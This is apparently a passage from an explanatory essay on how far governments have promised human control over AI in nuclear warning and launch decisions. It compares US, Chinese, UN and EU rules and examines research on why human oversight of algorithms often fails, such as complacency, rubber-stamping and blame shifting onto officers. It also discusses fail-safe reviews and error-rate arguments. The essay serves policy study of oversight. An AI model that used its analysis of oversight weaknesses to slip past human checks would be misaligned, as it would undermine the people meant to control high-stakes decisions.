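Several governments have promised that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but they have promised much less about the warnings and advice those people will rely on. An officer with the formal power to decide can still pass on an AI system's mistake if they see only the system's conclusion.

### What governments have promised about nuclear launches

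In July 2022, the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" includes at least some of the work of detecting and assessing an attack, so the promise requires people to take part in that work, though it doesn't rule out using AI.

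Two of the three also made their own promises that year. Britain promised in its defence AI strategy to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control however it used AI. The Biden administration promised in its Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions "to initiate and terminate" nuclear use. A later administration can replace such a review.

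China made a similar but narrower promise on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru. They affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This doesn't cover informing the decision or executing it. The two governments could let software detect an attack, estimate its size and recommend a response without breaking the promise, as long as a person made the choice.

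The following month, the US Congress put a promise into law in the annual defence act. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* makes it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. Mondaq's *Lawmakers Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill* summarised the section as keeping a human in the loop for actions that inform presidential decisions as well as those that implement them. But the enacted policy statement mentions only execution.

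Congress also thought AI could help secure early-warning networks. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop Section 1638, explains in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning while people keep the final decision. The section is law, but it sets no penalty, test or reporting duty.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), adopted on 1 December as resolution 80/23, has the broadest wording. It demands "human control and oversight" over each country's entire nuclear command, control and communications. It also urges nuclear-armed countries to publish policies stating that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" to use nuclear weapons. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind governments, even when they contain the word "demands".

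The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained. China was not among the nine opponents, so it must have abstained.

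Three of the states that opposed the resolution had promised human control in 2022, so a vote against it was not necessarily a vote for automatic launch. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes an American objection to "creating a global governance regime" for AI, but that objection concerned a separate resolution on military AI in general.

### Promises and proposals in 2026

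In September 2026, Democratic members of Congress Ted Lieu and Ed Markey asked President Trump to seek Xi's commitment to human control of nuclear launches, according to The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026). At the White House the following week, Xi called for AI safeguards while Trump resisted restrictions, The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported.

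Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement he described covers far more than nuclear weapons, but having a person "involved" could mean much less than having a person in control. Udinmwen pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

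Vladimir Putin joined the two leaders in a three-power declaration on the same day. In the full text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three leaders repeat that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on nuclear risks. The text does not mention AI or human control. Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

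Russia's public commitments are therefore the weakest of the three. Resolution 80/23 notes promises by China, the United States, France and Britain, but cites none by Russia, which voted against it. This doesn't show that Russia plans to automate launches. Soviet leaders rejected a fully automatic mode for Perimeter although no international rule required them to.

The United States may adopt a stronger rule if the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 becomes law. Judging by a summary from PolicyRisk, the bill appears to restrict the use of AI to decide a nuclear launch.

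| | What people must control or take part in | Legal force | Warning and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Britain and France, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision | Political promise | People must take part |
| China and US, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political promise | Open to automation |
| Section 1638, 2024 | Execution of the president's decision | US law, but only a statement of policy | Open to automation |
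| UN resolution, 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications | Not binding | Under human control and oversight |
| Trump and Xi, 2026 | Major military actions | Spoken account of an agreement | Open to automation |

Suppose a leader switches on a fully automatic version of Perimeter during a crisis, and it launches after detecting nuclear explosions. The leader could claim to have made "the decision to use nuclear weapons" by switching it on, so that wording may not prohibit the system. The system would break the American principle more clearly, because nobody would take a positive action to carry out the launch.

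Armed forces already use AI for advice, which the promises allow. In March 2026, the commander of US nuclear forces called AI "integral" to the command's mission because it helps to analyse and interpret large amounts of data, as quoted in Daryl Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026). The commander was not describing a system that recommends launches, and Scharre and Depp found that the Pentagon was giving nuclear command low priority in its AI plans. But a promise that covers only the launch order would still allow a system that recommends a launch.

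### Article 22 and decisions about individuals

The European Union has a rule with much more legal force, though it does not apply to nuclear weapons. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company that violates this right can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

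There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

The word "solely" creates a loophole, because an organisation could have a clerk approve whatever the computer proposes. European data protection authorities have therefore advised that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. The court held that calculating a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant credit.

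No one has read a nuclear promise as covering any assessment that a leader "draws strongly" on. If the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi were read that way, it would apply to an AI system that reported a 98% chance of attack, even though the president would still give the order.

If Article 22 had applied to Michigan's fraud software, the agency would have needed a law that authorised its automatic findings and protected claimants. But findings that involved an investigator would have fallen outside the article if that involvement was real, and the state later reversed 44% of them.

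When the European Commission proposed a forerunner of Article 22 in the early 1990s, it wanted people to be able to take part in important decisions about themselves. It also feared that officials would give too much weight to a computer's seemingly objective answer and abandon their own responsibility. The danger of a false positive does not explain Article 22 very well. The harm has to be significant, but the exceptions do not depend on how often the system is wrong, and a person can consent or object to an algorithm regardless of its accuracy.

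### The talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without further action by a person. The Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that countries at a UN arms conference in Geneva committed on 21 November 2026 to developing regulations for these weapons by 2028. The agreement was weaker than campaigners wanted and leaves open whether the rules will be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that opposition from the United States, Russia and other arms producers had weakened the agreement.

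Most countries want to go further. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly voted 164 to 6 for a resolution calling for progress towards negotiations. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained.

Earlier drafts discussed in Geneva would limit the kinds of target such a weapon may attack, and where and for how long it may operate. These limits could suit air defence better than simply requiring human approval. For example, a Patriot battery could use its automatic mode against ballistic missiles in an area closed to friendly aircraft, but need a person's permission elsewhere. The limits would reduce false positives by changing the base rate, rather than relying on an operator to catch each mistake within a minute.

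Responsibility has been at least as important in these talks as accuracy. In 2019, the participating governments adopted guiding principles, one of which is that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Many campaigners also object on grounds of dignity, arguing that a machine shows no respect for a person's life when it selects them as a target. Both arguments would apply even to a weapon that never misidentified anyone.

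### Whether the rules are really about false alarms

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the Security Council in September 2025 that "Humans must always retain authority over life-and-death decisions." He was speaking about AI and international security, where the decision is whether to kill people. Taken literally, his statement would also forbid implanted defibrillators, which shock the heart automatically to save the patient's life. The difference suggests that many supporters of human control object to machines killing more than to machines making high-stakes decisions.

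Resolution 80/23 addresses error more than the other nuclear texts do. It warns that AI could produce misleading outputs, shorten the time available for decisions and increase the risk of accidental use, but it sets no level of accuracy at which a country could remove the person from the decision.

The 2022 American promise seems to be mainly about authority, because it requires a human in the loop for decisions to "terminate" nuclear use as well as to start it. A rule meant only to prevent false launches would let a machine cancel a launch, perhaps when the satellites detected nothing, since a wrong cancellation would cause a miss, not a false positive. Requiring a human for cancellations makes sense if the aim is to keep the president in command, and also if the government fears that an enemy might trick the machine into cancelling a genuine order.

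If a rule exists because machines make too many mistakes, better machines could eventually make it unnecessary. Better accuracy would not remove the case for a rule based on dignity or responsibility, but supporters of that rule would have to accept some mistakes that a machine would have avoided.

### Why human oversight often fails

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviews 41 policies that require some form of human oversight and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. They struggle to judge an algorithm's quality, often accept its mistakes and often override it when it is right. The bail research supports his argument, since about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

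Green's second objection is that oversight can give a flawed system legitimacy. An agency can answer complaints about a bad algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. The official then takes the blame for errors they had little chance of catching, while the people who built and bought the system avoid blame. The officer the Army reprimanded after the F/A-18 shootdown was in much the same position.

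Green was writing about government services such as courts and benefits offices, but the argument also applies to promises that a human will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Such a promise sounds reassuring, and it may make people less likely to ask whether the warning system deserves to be trusted.

John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues draw a different practical rule from similar evidence. Their paper *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (2019) argues that people become complacent when they supervise a machine that is usually right. It recommends using algorithms for high-stakes decisions only where the machine is significantly better than people, except in special circumstances.

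For example, suppose a person working alone acts wrongly in two out of 1,000 harmless cases, and a machine does so in three. If the person supervises the machine and catches only a tenth of its errors, together they will act wrongly in 2.7 cases, which is worse than the person alone. But if the machine acts wrongly in only one out of 2,000 harmless cases, the pair will do better than the person alone even if the supervisor catches nothing.

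For nuclear warning, this standard is stricter than most of the national promises. It would keep an AI system out of high-stakes assessments, not just the launch order, until someone had shown that it outperformed officers. Engineers might be able to show this for recognising rockets, but not for recognising a nuclear missile attack, because none has ever happened.

### What would make human approval useful

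Defenders of human control can reply that Green's evidence comes mostly from badly designed oversight. Poor results are unsurprising when a person has no time, no separate information and no real power to disagree. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 ended safely because officers had several minutes and direct feeds from the satellites and radars.

A rule could require those conditions, for example by forbidding a launch based on a single type of sensor or by requiring command posts to keep a feed that does not pass through the AI system. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Such rules would be more useful than a promise that a person will give the final order, but a rival would find them hard to verify because they apply to the inner workings of a secret system.

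Freedom to refuse is harder to provide. In 1973, Harold Hering, a US Air Force major training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off missile duty and later discharged him. Launch crews check whether an order is authentic, but not whether the warning behind it is true. If every crew member could refuse, a false alarm would be less likely to cause a launch, but an enemy might doubt that the United States would retaliate. Freedom to disagree matters more for the people who assess warnings and advise the president, because they can refuse to confirm an alarm with less effect on deterrence.

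The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) argues that keeping a human in the loop is important but not enough. Its author, Isabelle Williams, points out that AI can influence how leaders detect threats and interpret warnings, or speed up events until leaders have to rely on it. She wants every nuclear-armed country to hold fail-safe reviews, which are regular, independent examinations of how its nuclear and related systems could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

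The United States has conducted such reviews before. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN, led one for the Pentagon in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021. Williams thinks AI undermines several assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that engineers can test a system adequately and that it will mostly behave as designed.

A fail-safe review would partly meet Green's demand that agencies prove oversight works before they rely on it. Reviewers could give officers a mixture of true and false warnings and count how many mistakes the officers catch. They could also look for faults that affect several safeguards at once, like the NORAD message that carried false numbers to three command posts. But no review could show that fewer than one in 10 million alarms would lead to a false launch, and the public would have to trust conclusions based largely on secret evidence.

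### If machines judged warnings better than people

If a machine became demonstrably better than officers at telling real attacks from false alarms, Sheridan and Parasuraman's criterion would favour the machine. That would give someone who cares only about expected harm a strong argument against reserving the decision for a person. Woods would add that preferring the less accurate officers is a prejudice against machines and could lead to millions of deaths.

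But a country with a better machine could keep the officer and require both to agree before any launch. A false launch would then need both to be wrong, so it could not happen more often than the machine's own false positives, however bad the officer's judgement was. This holds only if designers don't make the machine easier to trigger because they expect a person to check it.

Requiring the officer's approval leads to more missed attacks. Suppose the officer would refuse half of the justified launches and nearly all of the unjustified ones. With the same harms and base rate as in the earlier example of a rare catastrophe, requiring approval is worthwhile if the machine's false-positive rate is above about one in 20 million. Below that rate, the officer prevents too few false launches to make up for the additional missed attacks.

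The accuracy argument for human approval could therefore stop holding, but only if the machine were extraordinarily reliable. Showing that its false-positive rate was below one in 20 million would take about 60 million realistic trials without an error. Until then, uncertainty about the machine is a reason to keep the officer's veto. A country with vulnerable missiles might disagree, because a missed attack would do it more harm. It might also value automation because it can make a threat more credible.

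Supporters of the rule also make an argument that does not depend on error rates. A perfectly accurate warning establishes that missiles are coming, but not that killing millions of people in return would do any good. Leaders can write instructions beforehand for the attacks they expect, but they can't foresee every case, such as a launch by a rebellious commander whose government is asking for time to stop the next one. A person who learns of this in time can take it into account.

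The rule is also simple enough for rivals to agree on, which is an advantage when other agreements are failing. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that cooperation may have better prospects on issues that involve both AI and nuclear weapons than on other issues in either field. Governments can agree that a person must approve every launch, but they could hardly negotiate a maximum error rate that none of them can measure. Proving that a rival keeps the promise would still be nearly as hard as proving that it has built a Dead Hand.
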